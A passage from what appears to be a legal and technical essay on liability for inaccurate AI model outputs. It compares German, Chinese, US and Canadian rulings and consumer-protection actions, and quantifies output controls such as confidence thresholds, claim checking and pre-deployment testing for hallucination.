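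German lawyers disagree about whether the Munich and Berlin decisions conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the two courts took markedly different views of what a search engine does, and prefers the Berlin court's view. It argues that summaries result from prompts, models and outside sources together, and that operators will suppress too much if they are held responsible for every sentence. SKW Schwarz considers the outcomes compatible because the overview in the Munich case went well beyond its sources, while the one in the Berlin case did not.

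The second reading is more convincing. Trademark law concerns whether a company uses a sign to promote its own goods, not whether it has made a false claim about someone. Grünecker's worry about suppression is reasonable for a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake, since the person concerned can sue the newspaper. It has less force for an invented conviction, because nobody loses useful information if Google removes it, and the doctor has no one else to sue.

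Companies may also be able to use competition law against false answers. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that, according to a regional court in Frankfurt, Google could be obstructing competitors with false AI texts, which could justify an injunction under antitrust law. That argument depends on Google's power in the search market, so it would be of little use against a small developer or to a private person.

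In all the cases against Google, Google both developed the model and ran the product. It is less clear to whom the German reasoning would apply if the lender built a public chatbot on another company's model. The lender would be offering the AI to users, but the developer would have more influence over its algorithms. An injunction against the lender would be the obvious first step, because the statement would appear on its website. A developer that only publishes a model for download does not show anyone a statement about anybody, and it would be hard to call the output the developer's own.

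### China asks for effort

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a much stricter rule. Its draft measures would have required content produced by generative AI to be true and accurate, and providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. If users reported unlawful output, a provider would have had three months to retrain its model so that it could not produce the same content again.

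No language model developer could have met the first of these requirements, because even a model trained only on true sentences will get some rarely mentioned facts wrong. In July 2023 the regulator and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures, which took effect that August and require less. A provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. The rule on training data changed in the same way, from guaranteeing accuracy to taking effective measures to improve it. Retraining is still a possible response to unlawful content, but it no longer has a three-month deadline.

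The duty therefore applies as soon as a provider opens a service to the public in China, even if the provider does not yet know what people will ask. Purpose has some influence, since a regulator can expect more from a medical service than from one that writes stories, and the measures tell providers to disclose which users, occasions and uses a service suits. But a general chatbot is itself a type of service, however varied its uses.

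Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes how a Chinese chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot's reply reaffirmed the information and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The information was wrong, and the student sued the company in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

The court dismissed the claim. An AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. The court also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so manufacturers' strict liability for defective goods did not apply and the student had to show fault. The court found no fault because the provider had warned users of the system's limitations and put safeguards against hallucination in place. The student had also suffered no actual harm.

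This outcome is natural under a rule that requires measures instead of results. If a company could be at fault for a single wrong answer, the softer wording of 2023 would have changed very little. The ruling gives some weight to warnings combined with safeguards, but it does not establish that warnings alone would be enough. A developer that printed a disclaimer under every answer but did not try to reduce errors would have a much weaker case.

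A duty of effort suits a general-purpose developer because many measures that reduce false answers don't depend on knowing how the model will be used. The developer can train the model to admit uncertainty, connect it to a search tool and fix errors that users report. It is harder to decide how much effort is enough. A court will probably compare the developer with its competitors, so if the whole industry is careless, the standard will be low. Ordinary users also have no good way to find out what a developer did in training. And when a careful developer's chatbot still makes a serious mistake, the person it harms receives no compensation.

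The Hangzhou case involved a false statement about a campus, and the stakes were small. The Interim Measures separately forbid services from infringing other people's reputation, privacy and other personal rights. A person whom a chatbot wrongly called a criminal would rely on that prohibition and on China's Civil Code, and a court might expect far more of the provider than the Hangzhou court did.

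### A seller's promise as the standard

Consumer protection law can hold a model to an exact accuracy standard that no lawmaker set, because sellers often set one themselves. Workado, an American company, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive claims in trade, alleged that independent tests had found the tool only 53% accurate on general texts.

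Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but tests put its accuracy at 53%, about the same as a coin toss. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, while Workado told customers that the tool had been developed with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98% claim might therefore have been defensible for student essays, but it was misleading because Workado sold the tool for other kinds of writing too.

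The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness unless they are true and the company has reliable evidence for them when it makes them. The order does not require the detector to reach 98% or any other figure, so the company can comply by improving the tool or by advertising it more modestly. More modest advertising would leave the tool as inaccurate as before, but fewer people would pay for it in the belief that it works.

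Texas had reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose product summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one per 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and had misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that, if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor assess them. It must also tell customers about the product's limitations and known harmful uses.

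A hospital would find the number alone hard to assess. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 representative summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The rate also depends on how the company defines "severe". A company that counts only errors likely to kill a patient will report a much lower rate than one that also counts a wrong dose of a mild painkiller. The settlement addresses this by requiring Pieces to disclose its definition, which is probably more useful to a doctor than a minimum score would have been.

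In both cases, the regulator could take the standard for accuracy from the company's claim instead of having to derive it from the product's purpose. Workado named a task, telling human from AI writing, and the result customers could expect, so the FTC only had to compare that claim with the evidence. The same method works for a general-purpose model. If a developer advertises its model as 99% accurate at summarising legal documents, an authority can hold it to that figure for legal summaries without considering what else the model might do.

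Vague claims set a much weaker standard. Google's claim that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate could mean 80% or 99.9%, and Google does not define "accurate". American law also tolerates "puffery", meaning boasts so general that no sensible buyer relies on them. A developer that calls its model "our most reliable yet" has promised very little, because the previous one may have been unreliable.

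A developer that says nothing about accuracy is safer still, because there is no claimed figure to compare with test results, even if the model is wrong half the time. But in *International Harvester*, a 1984 decision about tractors, the FTC said that offering a product for sale can imply that it is reasonably fit for its intended uses. Relying on explicit claims was supposed to avoid the question of what the model is for. An implied claim of fitness brings that question back, because a general-purpose model has no settled list of intended uses.

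Under this rule, a developer takes a legal risk if it tests its model on questions about private individuals and publishes a poor method or a flattering result, but not if it never runs the test. A duty to measure and disclose would remove this incentive to stay silent, because every developer would have to make a statement that an authority could check. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to declare an accuracy level in the instructions.

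Disclaimers have their narrowest role here. They can make a claim more precise, as when a seller states next to its 98% accuracy claim that the figure applies only to academic essays. But the FTC has long held that a qualification must be clear and prominent, and that it does not cure a false claim. A line in the terms of use saying that outputs "may be inaccurate" would therefore not have helped Workado defend its 98% claim.

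### The unpaid bills again

Suppose now that a public chatbot run by the developer produces the false sentence about the woman's electricity bills. A loan officer reads the sentence and rejects her application. The developer warns on the chatbot's pages that it can make mistakes, and the terms forbid using it for credit decisions.

| Rule | What has to be shown | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
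| US defamation law, as in *Walters* | A reasonable reader could take the sentence as fact, the developer was at fault, and the law allows damages | Can defeat the claim if the reader knew better, and is evidence of care |
| German law on reputation, as in Munich | The sentence is false and damaging, counts as the operator's own, and may reappear | Probably small |
| China's duty on services, as in Hangzhou | The provider did not take adequate measures, and the error caused harm | Helps to show that there was no fault, alongside safeguards |
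| Consumer protection law, as in Workado | The seller claimed more accuracy than its evidence supported | Can narrow a claim but not contradict it |

In Germany she could probably get a court order against the false statement within weeks, especially if she had complained and the developer had done nothing, but the order would not get her the loan. To get compensation, she would have to prove fault, as in the United States, and the developer would point to its warning and its ban on using the chatbot for credit decisions. In an American court, the ban might help the developer argue that it took reasonable care. The ban would help less if the developer knew that lenders were ignoring it, or if the developer's own advertising showed a bank using the chatbot.

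The Chinese rule would focus on what the provider did before the answer appeared. If its safeguards were as good as any other provider's, she would probably lose a claim based on the accuracy clause alone. She would do better to argue that the sentence harmed her reputation.

Consumer protection law would help her least. She did not buy the chatbot, no advertisement misled her, and one false sentence would not disprove an advertised accuracy of 99%. An authority that checked 1,000 answers and found 40 errors would have a strong case against the developer, and its order might protect later applicants from similar errors.

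The rules about reputation also depend on the defamed person finding out about the false answer. A publisher can search for its own name, and the doctor in Aachen had a colleague who noticed, but a rejected loan applicant usually does not see what the loan officer typed. An error that damages nobody's reputation, such as telling a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, may never give rise to a claim, even if it does more harm.

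The outcome changes again if the lender runs the model privately in a system only its staff can use. China's Interim Measures do not cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. Under the Munich reasoning, responsibility would fall first on the lender, because it chose the system and gave it to its staff. A developer that published the model for download, offered no chatbot of its own and never advertised an accuracy figure could fall outside all these rules, even though its model generated the sentence.

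## Can controls on outputs take the place of an accurate model?

Most of the rules described so far concern what reaches a reader. A company could therefore leave its trained model unchanged and use an output control, such as a filter or a source check, to stop the false sentence about the unpaid bills before anyone reads it. This approach suits a general-purpose model because each deployer can add the controls its own use requires. How well it works depends on how many errors the controls catch, how many correct outputs they block, and how accurate the model was to begin with.

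### The controls and who can apply them

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to answer from them. At the lender, the collection would be the applicant's file, so the model's facts would come from the file instead of from its training.

In a claim check, a second program, often another language model, splits the finished draft into single statements and looks for a passage that supports each one. It deletes the unsupported statements or flags them for a person. Retrieval alone is not enough, as Google's overview of the Munich publisher shows. The system had found web pages but still made claims that none of them contained. A claim check might have caught those claims, but it would not catch a customer's false accusation against a technician, because the complaint supports it.

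A confidence threshold makes the system decline to answer when it is too likely to be wrong. A name block compares each output with a list of people or statements and withholds any match, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT when it cannot correct an error. A name usually goes on the list only after someone complains. The block may withhold true statements about other people with the same name, and it can miss a sentence that identifies a listed person only by address.

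Labels and monitoring do not prevent errors by themselves. A label can show that AI wrote the text or how reliable it is, but a clerk who copies one sentence into a customer's file will probably not copy the label. Some respondents told the ICO that watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated, have limited use in text and do not last. Monitoring means reviewing samples of outputs or complaints afterwards and fixing any problems found. If the lender reviewed 300 random notes a month, it would find about 12 errors at an error rate of 4%, but usually none at 0.13%.

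| Control | What the developer can do | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Add web search to its own chatbot | Connect its own files |
| Claim check | Check its chatbot's answers against web pages | Check outputs against the files it holds |
| Confidence threshold | Train and test the model's confidence | Choose the threshold and enforce it |
| Name block | Block output from its own servers | Block output in its own system |
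| Label | Label its chatbot's answers | Label what its staff or customers read |
| Monitoring | Review use that passes through its servers | Review its own outputs and their consequences |

A developer that publishes its model for download can recommend all of these but enforce none of them.

### The threshold rule

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a rule to test questions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability c of being correct, then

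expected score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so the model should give it. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same answer has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the model should decline. It would still give an answer with a 95% chance of being right (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5).

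Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests. They would ideally base the penalty on real-world harm but consider that impractical, because harm varies with the application and its users. A deployer knows its application, so it can set t at one minus its break-even error rate. With the invented figures used earlier, t is 0.9 for the utility and about 0.9987 for the lender. The studio, which has no break-even rate, can set t at 0. All three can use the same model, and its developer does not need to know any of these numbers.

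The deployers do need a confidence figure they can rely on. If the model states 95% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, a utility with a threshold of t = 0.9 would release them and score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than declining every time. Calibration matters most near the threshold. The utility can ignore whether answers stated at 30% are right 40% of the time, because it will reject them anyway. The lender has to distinguish 99.8% from 99.9%, which takes thousands of checked notes.

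Calibration is also not sufficient. A model whose answers are right 80% of the time and all carry 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the utility would reject all of them and a deployer with t = 0.5 would accept all of them. The confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it has to cover the whole output. If a credit note contains 20 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that the note contains no error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

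### Do models follow a threshold?

The easiest way to apply the rule is to write it into the prompt. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. With one exception, the models declined more often as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

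Instructions can still greatly affect how often a model answers incorrectly. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 21% of the questions incorrectly and declined 63%. When it was instructed always to guess, wrong answers rose to 77%, while correct ones rose only from 16% to 22%. A deployer that writes "always give an answer" into its system could undo much of the developer's work to reduce hallucination.

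Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely responded to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that the penalty would be between 0.1 and 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, yet the models still answered almost everything. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o did respond to a stated confidence threshold, but it declined too readily. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, whereas it should have reached that even split at a threshold of 80%.

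Wang and colleagues instead took the decision about whether to answer away from the model, discarding answers whose stated confidence fell below the correct threshold. Their scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, and declining every question scores 0. On very hard academic questions with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but none reached 0. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on these questions and had a calibration error of about 50 percentage points, so many wrong answers still passed the threshold.

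Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested both methods on 12 versions of small, openly available models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. A deployer that saw only the 91% might think the models were weighing the risk of error, when they were mostly reacting to the wording.

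Moon then asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the result into a probability. Software released only the answers above t:

| Threshold t | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

The threshold worked roughly as a deployer would want, but at t = 0.9 the system declined 96% of the questions. A more knowledgeable model would have answered more of them. The conversion also did not always transfer. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the result at t = 0.75 was worse than declining everything. For one model, 100 questions with known answers were too few to beat that baseline at t = 0.75, while 200 were enough. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so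 the percentages will not apply to newer models, but a deployer will probably still need examples from its own use. The lender can calibrate on its old credit files, which the developer does not have.

### What retrieval and checking achieve

Technology firms recommended retrieval to the ICO as a way to ensure accuracy. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority also lists it as an accuracy measure, along with confidence thresholds and human review. The ICO accepted that some of the safeguards it had proposed were emerging practices that had not been robustly tested. It wrote that it had received "little evidence to demonstrate a technical measure's viability or lack thereof in practice". It therefore could not tell deployers which measures would be good enough.

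Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search or retrieval reduced hallucinations, but they warn that neither eliminates them. Training a model to score well on ordinary tests still encourages it to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search also does not prevent mistakes in counting or calculation. If the lender's system retrieves the right payslips but adds them up wrongly, the note will cite genuine documents but state the wrong income.

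In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study of possible Alzheimer's drugs, researchers told a language model to classify the evidence for a drug using only the research abstract it was given. They checked 50 classifications at random and found no invented evidence. The model disagreed with human experts on nine of the 50, each time calling weak or indirect evidence neutral when the experts called it positive. The audit did not include classifications made without the restriction, so it does not measure the restriction's effect. Finding no invented evidence in 50 outputs is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, far above what the lender could accept.

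Better measurements exist for a simpler check that needs no documents. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The percentages below follow from the paper's rounded scores:

| Model | Wrong, without and with the check | Correct, without and with the check | Declined with the check |
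|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined often. It also removed between 8% and 27% of the models' correct answers. Any deployer can add such a check because it needs no access to the model's parameters, but the deployer has to pay for a second answer and a comparison each time.

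This method works on guesses that vary, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It is much less useful against a falsehood the model learned from its training text and repeats every time. If many forum posts say that the woman never pays her bills, two answers may well both repeat the claim. A source check could catch that error if the lender has a reliable source.

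### A checker that catches 80% of errors

Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. The model again produces 10,000 outputs, of which 400 are wrong and 9,600 are correct. The checker stops 320 wrong outputs and 480 correct ones, so 60% of the outputs it stops are correct. The firm releases the other 9,200, which include 80 errors, and the error rate falls from 4% to 0.87%.

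In general, if e is the model's error rate, s the share of errors caught and f the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged:

remaining error rate = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Assume that staff redo every flagged output by hand, so those outputs save nothing, and that running the checker is free. With the same savings and error costs as before, the three firms would end up with:

| Firm | Saving minus cost, no checker | Saving minus cost, with checker |
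|---|---|---|
| Game studio | €19,800 | €18,360 |
| Utility | €12,000 | €16,800 |
| Lender | −€580,000 | −€101,600 |

The checker is worth its cost for the utility but not for the studio. The lender loses far less than before but still should not use the system, because 0.87% is more than six times its break-even rate of 0.13%.

The lender could add a second checker of the same quality. If the two made their mistakes independently, 16 errors would remain among 8,680 released notes, a rate of 0.18%, which is still slightly above the limit. A third independent checker would bring the rate below it. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because a badly scanned payslip that misleads one language model may well mislead the next two.

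A better model would help more. If the model's own error rate were 0.4%, a single checker would leave 8 errors in 9,470 notes, or 0.08%, and the lender would come out €6,940 ahead. With the better model but no checker, the lender would still lose €40,000. In this example, neither the better model nor a single checker is enough alone, but both together are.

A more accurate model does create a new risk that loan officers will start approving flagged notes without reading them. At an error rate of 0.4%, only 32 of the 530 flagged notes would be wrong, so officers would find no errors in the other 94%.

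### Does a filter satisfy the accuracy principle?

Suppose the developer's chatbot repeats the sentence about the woman's bills whenever someone asks about her, and the developer adds a filter to block it. Whether the filter is enough under the GDPR depends largely on where the inaccurate data are.

A filter that blocks a false statement about a person keeps that statement from misrepresenting them. If the model contains no personal data, as Hamburg's commissioner argued, the falsehood exists only in the output, and a filter that always works deals with all of it. The duty to take "every reasonable step" also helps the developer, because it is hardly reasonable to demand a step that nobody can take, and OpenAI says it cannot currently remove what a trained model has learned about a person.

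The answer is different if the model has memorised a false forum post, because the EDPB's view is that the model may then contain personal data. If the utility kept the false entry in the woman's file and only set its software to hide it from clerks, few lawyers would say that it had corrected or erased the entry. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person require an organisation to restrict its use of her data while it checks their accuracy, but the restriction is temporary and the duty to correct the data remains.

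A filter also works only where someone has installed it. The developer may block the sentence in its own chatbot while the lender uses the same model through another product or runs a downloaded copy. The filter may also miss the sentence when it is translated or loosely paraphrased. Even a successful block does not correct the sentence, and the woman may want a correction, as the public figure in noyb's first complaint did.

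On balance, a filter is a good remedy for a false statement that the model invents, at least in a service the developer runs itself, because there may be no stored sentence to correct and retraining would be hard to verify. A filter is a weak remedy for a memorised falsehood, especially if the developer keeps distributing the model. Even for invented statements, the developer should have to show that the filter still works when the wording changes, since the GDPR requires it to demonstrate compliance.

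Regulators have given developers little basis for relying on output controls in place of an accurate model. The EDPB's taskforce left the question open, and the Canadian federal regulator conditionally resolved its complaint because of changes that went well beyond a filter.

The question is easier under the other laws. The Munich injunction forbids Google to show certain statements in its overviews, so Google could comply by using a reliable filter, whatever the model has learned. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to a whole high-risk system, including its filter, so the lender can measure accuracy with the filter switched on. The lender should also state how many notes the system declines to write, because the system could reach almost any accuracy level by declining the difficult ones.

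### The accuracy paradox

Fewer errors may also lead people to trust a system too much and check it less, as Li and colleagues' accuracy paradox predicts. They argue that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% makes it hard to tell which answers are wrong, especially in law and medicine. The argument applies to output controls as much as to better models, since loan officers see notes with fewer errors in both cases.

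The evidence that greater accuracy leads to misplaced trust is thin. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues and an earlier article by Li, but report no experiment of their own. They also cite work in which an AI system's tone changed people's decisions, and an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored its arguments to individuals and out-persuaded human opponents in 64.4% of cases. Those results concern persuasion and do not show that people check a system less after its error rate falls.

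The paradox is also limited, because a control that removes 80% of errors can increase the number that get through only if readers had been catching more than 80% of them. The checker in the example cut the lender's errors from 400 to 80. If loan officers used to catch half of the 400, 200 got through, but now at most 80 would, even if the officers stopped checking altogether.

That is unlikely at the lender, where most wrong statements look like right ones. It is more plausible in a hospital where a pharmacist compares every AI-written prescription summary with the patient's chart. If the pharmacist catches 95% of 400 errors, 20 get through. If the control cuts the errors to 80 but the pharmacist relaxes and catches only half, 40 get through, and patients are worse off. The paradox is therefore a serious concern only where human checking already works well.

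A deployer can find out which situation it is in by planting known errors in a set of test notes, counting how many its staff catch, and repeating the exercise a few months after it introduces the control.

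## Can deployers carry the duty, and what if there is no deployer?

The best output controls depend on things that usually only the deployer has, such as the applicant's file and a threshold suited to the task. Many developers conclude from this that deployers should also carry the duty of accuracy. A lender that uses a model to write credit notes, for example, chose that use, holds the payslips that would reveal a mistake, and can stop using the system at any time. If the law puts the duty on the lender, nobody has to work out what a general-purpose model is for, because the lender knows the purpose of its notes.

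Deployers also see the results of their systems' errors, but they see some kinds of error more than others. A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it accepts repay, but if it rejects the woman because of the false sentence about her electricity bills, it never learns that she would have repaid. Its records will therefore show the losses from notes that were too favorable and almost none of the losses from notes that were too harsh. The utility is more likely to learn of its errors, since a customer whom it wrongly accuses of owing money will probably complain.

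Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. None of these duties requires a deployer to measure how often the system is wrong. That is the provider's task, although a lender that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

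### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

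*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information from its chatbot. Because Moffatt was a customer, Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

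The decision did not depend on who had built the chatbot. Air Canada gave no information about it, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The rule is convenient for customers because they can claim against the company they dealt with, whoever built its chatbot. It was also fair to Air Canada, which had written the policy that its chatbot got wrong and could have checked the answer against its own page.

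The lender's position is harder because it did not create the facts about the woman and may have no document showing whether she paid her bills. Moffatt's type of claim, negligent misrepresentation, would not suit her either, because it protects people who rely on a false statement, and here it was the lender who relied on one. The tribunal's decision also leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, which said that its terms excluded liability but never produced them.

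### How large a test has to be

A deployer that carries the duty needs to know how often its system is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n representative outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For an error rate below 1%, this gives about 300 outputs without a single error, and for 0.1% about 3,000. If the tester does find errors, the sample has to be larger:

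| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

Good systems often fail the zero-error version of the test. If the system's true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, the lender has a 78% chance of finding at least one error in 3,000 notes. The lender should therefore plan a larger test and decide its size in advance. If it kept adding notes until the result looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

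Suppose checking one note against the file takes ten minutes and costs the lender €40 an hour. A test of 3,000 notes then takes 500 hours and costs €20,000, as much as the system saves in staff time on its first 10,000 notes in the earlier example. A large bank can afford this. A credit union that writes 2,000 notes a year does not have enough of them to run the test. A company that sells the same tool to fifty credit unions could test it on files from all of them, if data protection law allows. It therefore makes sense for the AI Act to put the testing duty on the maker of such a tool.

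The sample also has to include enough files from every group that matters. If 5% of applicants submit foreign payslips, a random sample of 3,000 notes will include about 150 of theirs. Even if all 150 are correct, the lender can be 95% confident only that the error rate for those applicants is below 2%. To show with the same confidence that their error rate is below 0.1%, it would need another 2,850 of their files.

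### When the model changes

A test describes the system only as it was that day. Many deployers reach the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can change it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code. In a regulated industry, the firm may then have to assess the product again or notify its regulator.

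*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% within three months. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code, not from worse programming, but customers' software that expected plain code would still have failed. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that routing errors in August 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although customers' connection to the model had not changed.

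Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts and ran each prompt three to five times. Database and login tasks gave stable results across versions, but tasks that required strictly formatted output often went wrong when the model changed. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day. The researchers suspect that Anthropic made an unannounced change. Chance explains this equally well, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the trial was small and they ran it by hand through a public website.

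An update can also lower the overall error rate while creating new errors. Suppose the old model got six of the lender's 3,000 test notes wrong, and the new one gets only three wrong, but the old model got those three right. The error rate has halved, yet three applicants are worse off than they would have been under the old model. If the lender had built its checks around the old model's typical mistakes, those checks might miss the new ones.

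Developers announce in advance when they will withdraw a model. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. But its list gives GPT-4o only three months, from notice on 14 October 2026 to shutdown on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice, and users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61. Some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own withdrawal dates.

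Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October. Since then, Google has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a lender had spent those eight weeks testing Gemini 3.7 Flash, its results would have been for a model it was no longer using.

One full-time employee would need about three months to check 3,000 notes, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum notice. The lender can shorten the work if it keeps its old test files and the verified facts about each applicant. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results. The lender's staff would then concentrate on notes whose facts differ between the two models, but they would miss errors that appear in both versions.

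Chishti and colleagues recommend that deployers set written limits in advance for each kind of risk and block any update that breaches one. This is sensible, but a deployer cannot block an update for long if the developer is about to switch off the old model. A deployer that wants a model to stay the same can download an open one and run it on its own computers. It then goes without the developer's later improvements, and it may know less about the model from the start.

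### What developers disclose

Deployers would need to test less if they could build on the developer's own results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of public disclosure about their leading models. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Scores fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new points and stricter versions of some others. But several companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish.

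Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. If a question was in the training data, the model may have memorized the answer, and its score will then overstate how well it handles files it wasn't trained on, which include all the lender's credit files.

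All 13 companies published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had not disclosed how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for a deployer to be sure which model it tested. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose far more than average and stay in business, although IBM mainly serves firms that ask for such information.

The index measures only what companies publish, and a large customer may learn more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, describes a shift towards private disclosure and uneven progress in public disclosure. Private disclosure works for a bank with a large contract and a legal department, but it does little for the credit union and nothing for a rejected applicant who wants to know how reliable the system was.

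Documentation for openly available models has the same gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components and properties. The lists were technically valid but often incomplete on limitations, intended use and safety risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research with similar findings, including a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what users got in independent deployments.

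*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), whose authors include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for a deployer that builds a recruitment system on someone else's model. For each question, it notes what evidence the deployer could collect. The deployer can test by itself how deleting part of a CV changes a candidate's score, but it usually needs an open model to analyse what happens inside the model.

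For a closed model, the firm depends on what the developer chooses to share. Punzi and colleagues conclude that neither Annex XII nor the Code of Practice solves this problem. They add that the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary contract terms that Article 25 provides for. A bank that buys models has an interest in making developers disclose more, but the contract terms are missing regardless of who points it out.

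### How contracts divide the risk

Where there are no official terms, most deployers accept the developer's terms. The OpenAI and Anthropic business terms that applied in 2025 gave no warranty that outputs were accurate, and left customers to judge whether an output suited their use and whether a person should review it. Anthropic also required customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Both companies generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Google's additional terms for its Gemini models warned of inaccurate content and prohibited customers from using the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice.

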